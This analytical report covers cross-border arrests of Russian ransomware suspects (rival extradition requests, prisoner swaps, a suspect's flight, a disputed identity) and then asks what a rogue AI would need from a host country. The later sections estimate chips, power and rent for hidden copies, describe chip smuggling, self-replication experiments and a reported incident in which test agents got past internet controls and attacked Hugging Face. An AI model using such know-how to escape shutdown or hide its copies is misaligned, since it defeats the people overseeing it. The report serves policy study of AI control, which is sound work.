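Suppose 200 wanted hackers live in Russia. If half of them go abroad in a year and police catch one in 25, there are four arrests. Suppose those arrests frighten most of the others, so that only 20 travel the next year, but police improve and catch one in five. There are four arrests again, although 80 fewer hackers travelled, so the number of arrests doesn't show how many were deterred.

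A fall in arrests is also hard to interpret. It could happen because the threat of arrest keeps suspects from travelling, or because police are making less effort to catch them. So RFE/RL's observation, even if correct, could mean that American pressure has succeeded or that it has weakened.

Some wanted people probably travel abroad and return safely, but information about these trips is missing. If Recorded Future's unnamed source is right, Conti members flew to Dubai on private planes. A suspect deciding whether to travel may pay more attention to friends who returned safely from a holiday than to a press release about one who was arrested.

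Counting attacks before and after an arrest would be a more direct test of whether it deterred crime. The method has worked for booters, websites that knock other sites offline for a fee, because researchers can detect those attacks in internet traffic. Collier, Thomas and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. After an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with website seizures, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

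Ransomware may respond differently. Many booter operators and customers are young amateurs, who might be easier to scare than a professional with millions of dollars at stake. Ransomware attacks are also harder to count, since victims often pay quietly and groups do not list everyone they attack. A drop in one brand's victims may only mean that its affiliates have moved to another, so researchers would need to count attacks across all brands. They would also have to separate the effect of an arrest from that of a server seizure. Prosecutors say the seizures of February 2024, before Israel arrested Panev, greatly reduced LockBit's ability to attack.

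Measuring the effect on travel would require matching border or airline records against a full list of suspects, including those under sealed charges. Police are unlikely to publish such a comparison, but they may already have some of the data. German investigators read Qilin's messages for months and learned of one member's holiday in Japan in time to act. They may also know of any trips abroad from which other members returned safely during those months.

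## How arrests abroad fail: rival requests, prisoner swaps, flight and mistaken identity

Some suspects arrested abroad get home before appearing in an American court, others leave prison years early, and in one 2026 case the police may have arrested the wrong man.

### Rival requests from Moscow

In late June 2023, Kazakhstan detained Nikita Kislitsin, an executive at the Russian security company FACCT, because the United States wanted him. American prosecutors accuse him of trading in logins stolen from Formspring, a former social media site. Russia then made a competing request. That December its Prosecutor General's Office announced that Kazakhstan would send him to Moscow, where he was suspected of extortion and illegal access to protected data, according to RFE/RL.

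Russia had done this before. *Russia's Extradition Wars Are Not What You Think They Are* (Uren, 2023), a newsletter from the security publisher Risky Business, cites five earlier cases, going back to 2012, from a list by Uren's colleague Catalin Cimpanu. Cimpanu thinks the Russian authorities invent charges every time a foreign police force arrests a big Russian hacker.

Russian prosecutors can file a rival extradition request fairly easily, because an extradition court does not decide whether the suspect is guilty. They need a charge that is also a crime in the detaining country, a Russian arrest order and a formal request. The suspect will usually prefer Russia's request to the American one, and many countries let him consent to it, which spares Russia most of the court stage. If he does not consent, or if both requests go ahead, the local court typically rules on each one separately. If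 it approves both, the government has to choose between them.

Article 17 of the European Convention on Extradition, a 1957 treaty that binds Russia and most of Europe, lists what a government should weigh when two countries request the same suspect. The main factors are how serious the offences are, where they took place, which request came first, the suspect's nationality, and whether the country that receives him could later extradite him to the other.

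For a Russian hacker, the last two factors favour different countries. His nationality favours Russia, but the United States can deport him to Russia after he serves his sentence, whereas Article 61 of Russia's constitution bars Russia from sending him to the United States. A government that wants both countries to be able to prosecute him should therefore send him to the United States first.

Czech police arrested Yevgeny Nikulin in October 2016 over the hacking of LinkedIn. The United States sought his extradition, and so did Russia, over an online theft of a few thousand dollars in 2009. A Prague court found both requests lawful, and in 2018 the justice minister chose the American one. A US court sentenced Nikulin to seven years in prison in 2020, and he was back in Russia three years later, RFE/RL reports.

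Kazakhstan had less choice. It has no extradition treaty with the United States, but it shares a very long border with Russia, and both belong to a 1993 convention under which former Soviet states extradite suspects to one another. When Kislitsin was detained, Uren thought the arrest might mean that fewer countries were willing to shelter cybercriminals, and he expected Russia to lose more of these contests. He had some reason for optimism, since Georgia had recently extradited a Russian accused of selling password-cracking software, but Kazakhstan decided in Russia's favor.

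Gavin Wilde, a specialist in Russian cyber operations at the Carnegie Endowment, told Uren that Russia mainly wants others to see it as the equal of the United States. He thinks Moscow sees American indictments as bullying and feels it has to answer them. He said officials may also worry about what a hacker could tell the FBI about the security services, but he warned against assuming that the state controls every Russian cybercriminal.

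The Russian charges may also sometimes be genuine, which can be tested by looking at what happens to suspects once they are back in Russia. Hungary once sent two suspected arms dealers to Moscow although the United States wanted them. Direkt36's *Both Russian arms dealers Hungary extradited to Moscow* reports that a Moscow prison released the second, Vladimir Lyubishin Sr., without restrictions, according to his lawyer. The case did not involve hacking, but his release is what one would expect if Russia makes rival requests to get suspects home.

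Even a rival request that fails can delay extradition. In 2015, Israel arrested Aleksei Burkov, who ran two exclusive Russian hacking forums, and Russia fought his extradition to the United States for four years.

### Who goes home in a prisoner swap

During that fight, Russia jailed an Israeli woman to force an exchange for Burkov, according to Krebs on Security. Israel sent him to the United States anyway, where he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Just over a year later, the Americans quietly deported him to Russia, and Republican lawmakers demanded to know why. If his time in Israeli custody counted towards the sentence, he had served nearly six of the nine years, so his return does not necessarily mean there was a secret deal.

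Later exchanges were public. On 1 August 2024, Russia and several Western countries freed 24 prisoners. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that eight Russians were returned to Russia in exchange for 16 people, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich and the former US Marine Paul Whelan. Two of the eight were well-known cybercriminals. Roman Seleznev, the dealer in stolen card data whom the FSB had probably once warned, was serving 27 years. Vladislav Klyushin was serving nine years for trading shares on information from hacked press releases.

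In February 2025 the United States exchanged Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money, for Marc Fogel, an American schoolteacher whom Russia had imprisoned for possessing marijuana. Greece had earlier received rival extradition requests for Vinnik from the United States, France and Russia. It let France try him first, and the United States got him in 2022.

In January 2026 a prisoner swap freed Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, before France had extradited him to the United States. French police had arrested him in Paris in June 2025 on an American warrant. The Americans suspected him of negotiating ransoms for a ransomware group, which he denied. France let him go home in exchange for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher held in Russia. The United States, which had wanted to try Kasatkin, received no one in the swap.

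Some people who know the Russian underground say hackers count on such trades. In New Lines' *The Story Behind a Russian Hacker’s Arrest in the US*, Dzmitry Naskavets, a Belarusian who served 33 months in an American prison for a stolen-card service, says the Kremlin's message to hackers is "we'll trade you back". He calls it a directive from Putin but gives no evidence of one. He also works in the office of his wife, a defence lawyer whose clients include a Russian who might benefit from a swap.

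That client, Ruslan Astamirov, is a young LockBit affiliate from a village in Chechnya whom US officers detained when he tried to enter from Mexico in 2023. He told New Lines that he had known he might get caught, but he saw himself as a minor figure and expected a short sentence because he thought American law would resemble Russian law. He does not seem to have planned on an exchange. After his arrest, a visitor told his parents that he would be traded if there was a swap. Astamirov said he "wouldn't say no" to one, but another relative dismissed the visit, saying that many people in Chechnya make promises.

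A wanted Russian arrested abroad has poor odds of being freed in a prisoner swap. Lypko counts 72 such arrests since 2000. Even if that count includes Seleznev, Klyushin, Vinnik and Kasatkin, who were all swapped, only about one in 18 has been freed this way.

Suppose Viktor, the ransomware programmer, expects 13 years in an American prison if police catch him abroad, with a one-in-18 chance of a swap after five years. The swap would save him eight years, so the chance of one shortens his expected time in prison by a little over five months, which is unlikely to persuade him to travel. All four men went home after July 2024, so the chance may now be higher than the long-run figure. If it were one in four, it would shorten his expected time in prison by two years.

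Those two years would not be spread evenly among hackers. Seleznev's father sat in the Russian parliament. Klyushin had links to the Kremlin, and American authorities tied him to a Russian military intelligence officer charged with hacking the Democratic Party. Astamirov's father, by contrast, drove lorries. A swap also requires Russia to hold someone the other government badly wants back, which a hacker can't control. Seleznev publicly begged Russian officials for help and still spent ten years in American custody.

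So the claim is probably wrong about why people take up ransomware or travel abroad, but it is more convincing about what they do after an arrest. A suspect who hopes to be swapped has less reason to cooperate with prosecutors or name his partners, although Vinnik pleaded guilty and was still swapped.

### Maksim Silnikau's flight from Spain

Maksim Silnikau, the Belarusian creator of the ransomware platform Ransom Cartel, tried to get home without any government's help. The platform's code resembled REvil's, and he recruited affiliates on underground forums. According to ThaiCERT's *Creator of Ransom Cartel Ransomware Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison* (2026), they attacked at least 18 companies between 2021 and 2023 and caused more than $6.7 million in losses. One victim, a start-up developing surgical robots, could not work normally for two months.

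Silnikau lived in Switzerland and Spain, according to FindLaw. Spanish police arrested him on 18 July 2023. He fled while Spain was considering his extradition, and Polish authorities caught him on his way to Belarus.

The accounts don't mention a jailbreak, so Silnikau was probably on bail. Granting bail in an extradition case is particularly risky in Europe because most EU countries belong to the Schengen area, which has few passport checks at its internal borders. A suspect can travel from Spain to Poland without showing his papers, but he will normally have to show them when he leaves for Belarus. Silnikau was therefore most likely to be caught at the border with Belarus, which would have been very unlikely to hand him over once he had crossed.

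Sources disagree about the dates. CyberScoop puts the Polish arrest in July 2023 and the extradition in August 2023, while a caption in The Record's *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence* dates the Spanish arrest to July 2024. Reform.news' *Belarusian Hacker Sentenced to 16 Years in U.S. Prison* says Poland extradited him in 2024. He was most likely arrested in Spain in July 2023 and extradited from Poland about a year later. CyberScoop's dates would leave him about six weeks at most to get bail, flee across Europe, be caught again and be extradited.

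After his second arrest, Silnikau agreed to be extradited, and in 2026 an American court sentenced him to 16 years in prison. His sentence is more than two years longer than the one Yaroslav Vasinskyi received for his REvil attacks.

The escape delayed prosecutors but does not seem to have led to more victims. CyberScoop and Reform.news both report that Ransom Cartel stopped operating after the arrest in July 2023. An administrator on the run struggles to manage a website, pay affiliates and negotiate with victims, especially if he must assume that police are reading his messages.

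German police arrested Andrei Tarasov, a Russian and one of Silnikau's alleged accomplices, in Berlin on the same day that Spain arrested Silnikau. American prosecutors accuse both men of infecting millions of computers through malicious online advertisements. Tarasov spent six months in Berlin's Moabit prison and then returned to Russia, according to Cyber Security News, a trade site that relies on unnamed intelligence sources. If that is right, the Americans coordinated both arrests but eventually got only one of the men.

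### Two men named Aleksandr Ermakov

On 28 June 2026, Armenian officers detained Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian tourist, at Yerevan airport as he and his wife were about to fly home. The United States wants a man of that name over REvil attacks.

His lawyers say he is the wrong Aleksandr Ermakov. They identify the hacker as Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov, whom Western governments sanctioned in 2024 and who is serving a sentence in Russia that forbids him to travel. Their client is Aleksandr Yuryevich Ermakov, a former prison-service lawyer from Omsk. Russians use the patronymic, a middle name formed from the father's first name, to tell people with common names apart, but the US sanctions list leaves it out.

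Officials have confirmed very little of this story. According to PanARMENIAN.Net's *Минюст Армении рассматривает экстрадицию гражданина России Ермакова в США* (2026), Armenia's justice ministry has confirmed that it is considering his extradition and that he was detained at a foreign request in a computer-fraud investigation. Russia's foreign ministry has confirmed that it asked to visit him and raised concerns about his health. The US Justice Department has not announced any charges.

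Russian media are the only source for the contents of the American documents. The state news agency RIA Novosti says it has the charges, which cover attacks from April 2019 to July 2021. Other outlets date the American warrant to 26 June 2026 and describe an Interpol notice that calls the suspect one of REvil's administrators and puts his income at more than $13.7 million. The Hacker News points out that Izvestia, REN TV and Channel Five, which published most of these details, belong to the same media group, so they are not three independent sources.

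The claim of mistaken identity comes only from the defence and the family. The lawyers say he has basic computer skills and speaks no English. This proves little, because an affiliate can use a translation program and Astamirov never learned to code. The lawyers' theory is that the American papers gave only a first name and a surname, and that an automated check at the airport matched them to the wrong traveller.

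Some of the family's statements don't fit that theory well. Gazeta.ru's *Спутали с тезкой-хакером* (2026) quotes his brother as saying that the arrest warrant already contained his passport details. His wife says an officer showed her a photograph from her husband's social media page and asked whether it was him. Armenian police could have found the photograph and added the passport details after a computer flagged the name. But both may have been in the file from the start, which would mean somebody had deliberately linked this man to the charges.

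The timing also suggests that American investigators were following the Omsk Ermakov and believed he was their suspect. If the Russian outlets have the right date, an American court issued the warrant two days before the arrest, when he was probably already on holiday in Armenia and the sanctioned Ermakov was under a travel ban in Russia. If the investigators were wrong about him, the mistake was made in the investigation, and a better name check at the airport would not have caught it.

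Armenian officials can compare the tourist's passport with the US sanctions entry, which gives the hacker's date of birth as 16 May 1990. Russia could also help, because its police should have fingerprints of the man they convicted. If neither the birth date nor the fingerprints match, the tourist is not the sanctioned Ermakov. That would not fully settle the case, because the American charges might concern a third person or the tourist himself.

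Identity is one of the few factual points an innocent man can contest before extradition. If the Armenian court accepts that he is the person named in the request, he may have to prove in Texas that he is the wrong man.

Armenia initially ordered him held for 30 days. On 21 July his brother said the family had heard that this might be extended by 60 days, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянину Ермакову могут продлить арест в Армении на 60 дней* (2026). That would keep him in custody until about 26 September. The last reports, from late July, do not mention a decision on the extradition.

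### Releases in Yerevan

Other people detained at the same airport have got out quickly. Armenian police arrested the mathematician Mikhail Verbitsky there on 12 June 2026 because Russia wanted him. Meduza's *Russian math professor freed in Armenia* (2026) reports that he was released but could not leave the country. His lawyer said Armenia released him because Moscow had not sent a formal extradition request. In an earlier case, a Yerevan court refused to keep Sergei Mironov in jail while officials considered an American request for him over alleged transfers of military technology. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the court let him live freely in the city.

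Armenian police also reportedly detained Oleg Nefedov, the alleged founder of Black Basta. The security firm Trellix concluded from internal Black Basta chats leaked in 2025 that the group's leader was detained in Yerevan in June 2024 and was free within days. In the chats, he claimed that high-ranking officials had arranged for him to get out.

Nefedov's detention is easier to believe than the explanation for his release. A gang leader may exaggerate his protection, as Conti's members may have done. The cases of Verbitsky and Mironov show that a detainee in Yerevan can also get out because the paperwork is missing or a judge sees no need to hold him. Armenian court records would show whether anything unusual happened in Nefedov's case. Whatever the reason for the release, a few days of freedom may be enough for a suspect to fly to Moscow.

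### Moscow's travel warnings and the American reply

Since at least 2013, Russia's foreign ministry has advised citizens who might face American charges not to travel abroad, especially to countries that have extradition treaties with the United States. It repeated the warning in 2018, accusing the Americans of "hunting" Russians around the world. Meduza's *America's hunt for Russian hackers* (2017) counted at least a dozen Russian hackers arrested in foreign cities since the start of that decade, and noted that the ministry called these arrests "abductions".

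For a ransomware suspect this is sound advice, and it has the same effect as a published indictment. But it puts the Russian government in an odd position, because the ministry is telling people who may have committed crimes how to avoid a trial when prosecutors could try them at home under Russian law.

The United States replies that these are lawful extraditions reviewed by courts in the arresting country, and the record mostly supports this. Burkov had four years to fight his extradition in Israel, a Czech court examined the Russian request for Nikulin alongside the American one, and Mironov won his release from jail while his case went on. Governments can also send a suspect to Moscow instead, as Kazakhstan did, so they are not simply carrying out American orders.

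Seleznev's case is the exception. In July 2014 police in the Maldives, which had no extradition treaty with the United States, detained him at an airport as he was leaving after a holiday. They handed him to US Secret Service agents, who flew him to Guam, a US territory. No Maldivian court held an extradition hearing, so the usual American answer does not apply to Russia's complaint that he was seized without due process, and the complaint had some merit. But since *Alvarez-Machain*, American courts have been able to try a defendant however he was brought before them, and a Seattle jury convicted Seleznev in 2016.

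## What a rogue AI would need from a host country

Roman Seleznev was safe in Russia but was arrested on holiday in the Maldives. A rogue AI could not be caught this way, because it can reach a victim, a bank or another computer over the network without travelling.

### The fugitive and the program compared

| | Ransomware suspect in a haven | Rogue AI in a haven |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to leave | Holidays, family, money to spend | None |
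| Places it can be at once | One | Anywhere with suitable chips |
| Needs | A flat, a laptop, an internet connection | Chips, power, cooling, repairs, a fast connection and a way to pay |
| Moving elsewhere | One flight | The file copies quickly, but the chips stay behind |
| What stops it | Custody | Shutting down every running copy and securing every stored one |

A rogue AI that lost one server could continue on others, whereas Aleksei Volkov had no copy in St Petersburg to carry on after Italian police arrested him in Rome. Suppose an AI has one copy running in each of ten countries, and the authorities have an even chance of shutting down each copy within a year. If finding one copy doesn't help them find the others, the chance that they shut down all ten within the year is about one in a thousand.

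In practice, finding one copy would probably help investigators find the next. Copies that exchange messages or pay from the same cryptocurrency wallet leave a trail between them. In a similar way, material from raids in Ukraine led police to Karen Vardanyan.

Even shutting down every running copy might not be enough, because anyone with the weights on a disk and suitable chips can start the program again. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips, and a developer that deleted them all could not prove it to another state.

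A running copy of the AI needs far more from its surroundings than Viktor, the ransomware programmer, who can wait out a power cut. The AI runs on chips at a fixed address, which stop without electricity and overheat without cooling. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that data centres are costly to conceal and that their transformers, generators and cooling systems are vulnerable. When Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, the fire suppression systems also caused water damage.

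The host government also has power over the machines. Brookings notes that a data centre operates under local law, and that the government may be able to make its operator hand over data or change what the data centre does. A government sheltering a rogue AI, unlike one sheltering a hacker, would have to leave a data centre connected to the grid month after month while somebody kept it supplied with parts.

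That somebody would probably be a human who could sign leases, accept deliveries and replace failed components, and police can arrest humans. A Russian technician who knowingly looked after such a machine in Samara would have the same protection under Article 61 as Viktor, and would lose it the same way if he flew to Phuket. Russian police might also arrest him at home, as they did the managers of the hosting company Aeza.

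But many helpers would not know they were helping a rogue AI. A company that rents out servers may think its customer is a small software firm. In that case no arrest is needed, because the company can close the account as soon as it learns the truth.

### One copy and a thousand copies

How easily a rogue AI could hide depends on how much hardware it uses. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, at around 1 terabyte. To run at a useful speed, such a model must fit in the chips' fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight of them. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 128 for the model's working data. Manufacturers usually build eight such chips into one server, so one copy fits in a single machine.

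Two large American data centres show roughly how much electricity this takes. xAI's Colossus in Tennessee needs about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI computing sites. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at an estimated 100,000 newer chips and more than 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip.

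*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two Nvidia H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. The H200 is newer, has more memory and costs somewhat more, so the estimates below are probably a little low.

| | One copy | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | 8 | 8,000 |
| Power | 12 to 16 kilowatts | 12 to 16 megawatts |
| Rent for a year | $175,000 to $280,000 | $175 million to $280 million |

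One copy of the AI would draw about as much power as two electric cars charging at home. At the lower price, the $165,000 that Qilin demanded from one German company would cover renting the hardware for one copy for about eleven months. Running a thousand copies for a year would cost between a sixth and a quarter of the $1.1 billion that all ransomware victims paid in 2023.

These are rough figures for one kind of AI. Air and colleagues ran smaller models on one or two chips, and a less capable rogue AI would be correspondingly cheaper. A server can also work on many tasks at once, so a thousand copies could do the work of far more than a thousand hackers.

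Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power across different chips relative to one H100 chip. One copy of a rogue AI would use about one two-millionth of that. A server running it in Frankfurt or Ohio might look much like one running a customer-service program, and investigators would need a tip-off or a suspicious payment to find it. A single copy could therefore go unnoticed for a long time even in a state that cooperates fully, so it would gain little from a haven.

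A thousand copies in one building would be much easier to find. The site would need a contract with a power company, a thousand servers and about $15 million a month or more. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records could help reveal undeclared chips. A cooperative state could shut the site down once it knew about it, so an AI running on that scale would benefit from a host government that refused to do so.

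A rogue AI would also need such a government to train a more capable successor. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, although a few chips can run it afterwards. At the same power per chip, training would draw between 15 and 200 megawatts.

A rogue AI might try to avoid the problem by renting a thousand servers from ordinary companies around the world. That could work for jobs that divide easily, such as attacking many businesses at once. But the AI would need believable identities and steady payments at many companies, and each account would increase the risk of discovery. Training is harder to spread out because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Barnett warns that methods for training across distant sites are improving, which would make a haven less necessary for training too.

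### Where the chips are

A haven for an AI running at scale needs an uncooperative government and enough chips on its territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters, which are large groups of linked chips, were in the United States in May 2025. They put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute at less than 5 per cent.

The distribution of AI compute had changed little by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview from a research institute that tracks AI computing, includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

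Epoch AI's count for May 2025 had put China's share at 15 per cent. That count covers known clusters on a single date, while the newer, lower estimate tracks where chips have gone since 2022, so the difference does not show that China's share fell. Both may miss Chinese hardware. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for known Chinese clusters as a lower bound because little information about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

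Even a tenth of the world's compute is far more than a rogue AI would need. Epoch AI's research on smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a thousand copies of the AI would use less than 0.5 per cent of that. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the estimated computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, but the copies would not need a site as big as Colossus 2.

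The figures give only an upper limit for Russia. If the United States had three-quarters of cluster capacity in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, Russia shared the remaining tenth with the EU, Japan, India, the Gulf states and every other country. Its share was probably small. It might still be enough, because a thousandth of the world's stock would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run some 2,000 copies. But Russian banks, internet companies and armed forces presumably want those chips too, and an AI that needed many of them would be much harder to accommodate there than in China.

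A chip and its user can be in different countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services. A rogue AI on a server in Moscow could rent more chips in Malaysia, but Malaysian police could then get to those chips.

An American company's data centre would make a poor refuge even in an uncooperative state, since the company could cut off a customer remotely unless the local government took over the building. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

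### Chip controls and smuggling

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to Russia and China. It can do this because so few companies make them. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Despite the restrictions on China, American policy now allows licences to export the H200, the chip in the example above. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. China also makes its own chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

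Smugglers have made up part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country.

Epoch AI estimated these numbers in two ways. It collected allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and unnoticed cases. Separately, it estimated how many smuggled chips dealers inside China were selling. A successfully smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and they overlap substantially. The range is still very wide, as expected when smugglers try to leave no records.

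Customs data also suggest this. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but customs offices in different countries sometimes record the same goods differently.

A thousand copies would need 8,000 chips, just over one per cent of the median estimate of chips smuggled into China. Brookings notes that the H100 and H200, unlike some larger AI processors, are small enough to smuggle. Export controls therefore probably could not stop a determined government from collecting enough chips for a rogue AI to run on a worrying scale. They are a greater obstacle to training, since 100,000 chips would be about 15 per cent of that estimate. Controls also make chips scarcer and more expensive, which gives a host government more reason to keep them for itself.

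Smuggling may even help a rogue AI to hide. Barnett notes that smuggled chips can lack the formal records that investigators would otherwise follow, so the host government itself might not know where all the chips are. Smuggled chips are also harder to maintain, because the buyer probably can't return broken ones to Nvidia.

### Whether an AI could get there by itself

An AI that needs a human accomplice to copy it can go only where the accomplice can take it. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can copy themselves to new computers without help.

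The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes tests of simplified versions of the steps a rogue AI would need to take, such as buying computing power and setting up a copy of itself. The best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in early 2023, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

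Those results are more than a year old, and models have since improved at copying. In experiments published in May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research told models to break into test computers and set up a working copy of an AI there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both copied a smaller open model because they had no access to their own weights. The best open model copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts.

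In one run, an open model on a computer in Canada copied itself to the United States, the American copy copied itself to Finland, and the Finnish copy copied itself to India. This took two hours and 41 minutes, while moving Vladimir K. from a Japanese cell to a German one took 129 days. None of the four countries is known as a haven for hackers, but a program that moves this fast might already be in another country by the time police in one had contacted police in the next.

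However, the researchers made the task easy. Each target had one simple weakness, no real defences and suitable chips, and the researchers told the AI which computer to attack. Few computers on the open internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They also stopped the run after three copies, so it does not show how long a copy would survive once an administrator noticed someone using expensive chips without paying.

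These tests measured what models can do when told to. The UK AI Security Institute had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models sometimes did try, for example after learning that their developers would replace them, but researchers had set up those situations to see how the models would react.

### Who stopped the attack on Hugging Face

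An incident in July 2026 came closer to a rogue AI than any of these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models the company was testing for hacking skills got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them complete the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, separately running instances of the models, used an unsanctioned channel during that week.

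The agents were in OpenAI's own research environment, according to the company's technical report of August 2026, and had not moved to another country. They used a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud company, as a relay and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the models themselves ran on computers that OpenAI controlled.

Two companies stopped the attack, each on its own systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. It stopped the tests around then, locked down the weights by 23 July, and on 25 July ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

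Neither company needed another state's consent to do this. If the models had been running in a data centre in a haven, Hugging Face could still have cleaned its own servers, as ransomware victims do. But OpenAI could not have switched off the models, which could have attacked again the next day.

OpenAI also had trouble finding every version of the models on its own systems. On 29 July, six days after it reported that the whole family of models was shut down, it found and shut down one more version. A foreign government would find it much harder to account for copies in somebody else's data centre.

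No rogue AI is publicly known to have sheltered in an uncooperative state. This is weak evidence that no single copy has done so, since one copy could go unnoticed almost anywhere. It is better evidence that no rogue AI is running a thousand copies in Russia or China, because an operation of that size would use megawatts of power and somebody would have to pay for it.

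## Whether a host government would protect a rogue AI, and what other states could do

An operation that uses megawatts of power is hard to hide for long, but others may learn of it before its host government does. Whether the country becomes a haven depends on what its government is able and willing to do once it knows.

### Four positions a host government could take

Suppose a thousand copies of a rogue AI are running in a data centre outside Kazan, Russia, and breaking into hospital networks in Ohio. The Russian government might not know about them, or might know but be unable to stop them. It might also tolerate them because the victims are all abroad, or want the AI for itself.

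A government is protecting a rogue AI only if it knows the AI is there. Likewise, police aren't protecting Viktor, the ransomware programmer, if they have never heard that he lives in their town. A government has to choose whether to protect a suspect or an AI once a foreign government supplies the name or address, as the Americans did with Roman Seleznev. If Moscow received the address in Kazan and left the machines running, it could no longer claim ignorance.

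When a government is unable to act, it is usually because it does not control the territory. Ukraine could not have arrested Yuriy Rybtsov in Donetsk, because Russia holds the city. A region like that seldom has a large data centre, though, and a government that controls its territory can cut the power to a building. With AI, a government could also be unable to act because it has come to depend on the machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which proposes a framework for stopping AI systems that nobody controls, uses the term "systemic entrenchment" for how deeply an AI is embedded in critical infrastructure. If the copies had spread into the computers that run Russian banks and power stations, shutting them down might do more immediate damage than leaving them alone.

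Toleration is the option closest to Russia's bargain with its cybercriminals, in which they spare Russian victims and officials ignore their other crimes. An AI could follow that rule as easily as a person could, and some ransomware already does by checking a computer's keyboard layout before encrypting anything. But a ransomware affiliate needs only a laptop, whereas a thousand copies of an AI would tie up chips that Russia has other uses for. Toleration is therefore most plausible for a few copies, or for an AI that pays for its computing.

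A government might want the AI for itself, as the FSB did with hackers such as Dmitry Dokuchaev. The FSB needed Dokuchaev in person because nobody can copy a hacker's skills, but Russian officials who valued the AI could copy its weights, switch off the machines in Kazan and study it on computers with no internet connection. A government that thinks clearly about its own interest therefore has little reason to leave the rogue copies running. If Russia did bring the AI under control, other states would face a dangerous Russian weapon, but they could negotiate with Russia or threaten it.

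### Whether a government can threaten a program

Russia's bargain depends on punishment. When Russian police arrested Konstantin Kozlovsky, whose gang robbed Russians, other criminals could draw the lesson.

Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States doubt that threats would work on a rogue AI (*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, 2025). They point out that deterrence requires an adversary who perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes course. They think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share the incentives that make people do this. Once such an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power, they write, sanctions, legal liability and perhaps even military force may lose their effect.

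They are clearly right about prison. They are less convincing about electricity, because a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before achieving it. Gruetzemacher expects some deterrence for a related reason. He argues that if societies prepare well, an AI considering a bid for power has to account for a greater chance of failure. Nobody has evidence from a real case, so both views rest on assumptions about how such a system would reason.

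A host government's threat to cut the power is strongest when all of the AI's copies run in one building. If half of them run elsewhere, the government can shut down only the other half.

It would also be hard to tell if an AI had broken the bargain. Russian police learn that a hacker has attacked Russians because the victims complain. An AI that expected Moscow to shut it down one day would have a motive to quietly break into the controls of the local power grid or officials' email, and if it did no visible harm there, nobody would complain. It might also keep to the bargain only while it needed the building in Kazan.

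The host can still threaten the people who look after the machines. This would give Moscow some control over an AI that depends on human helpers, and much less over one that can hire replacements online.

### Why a host might ignore the danger to itself

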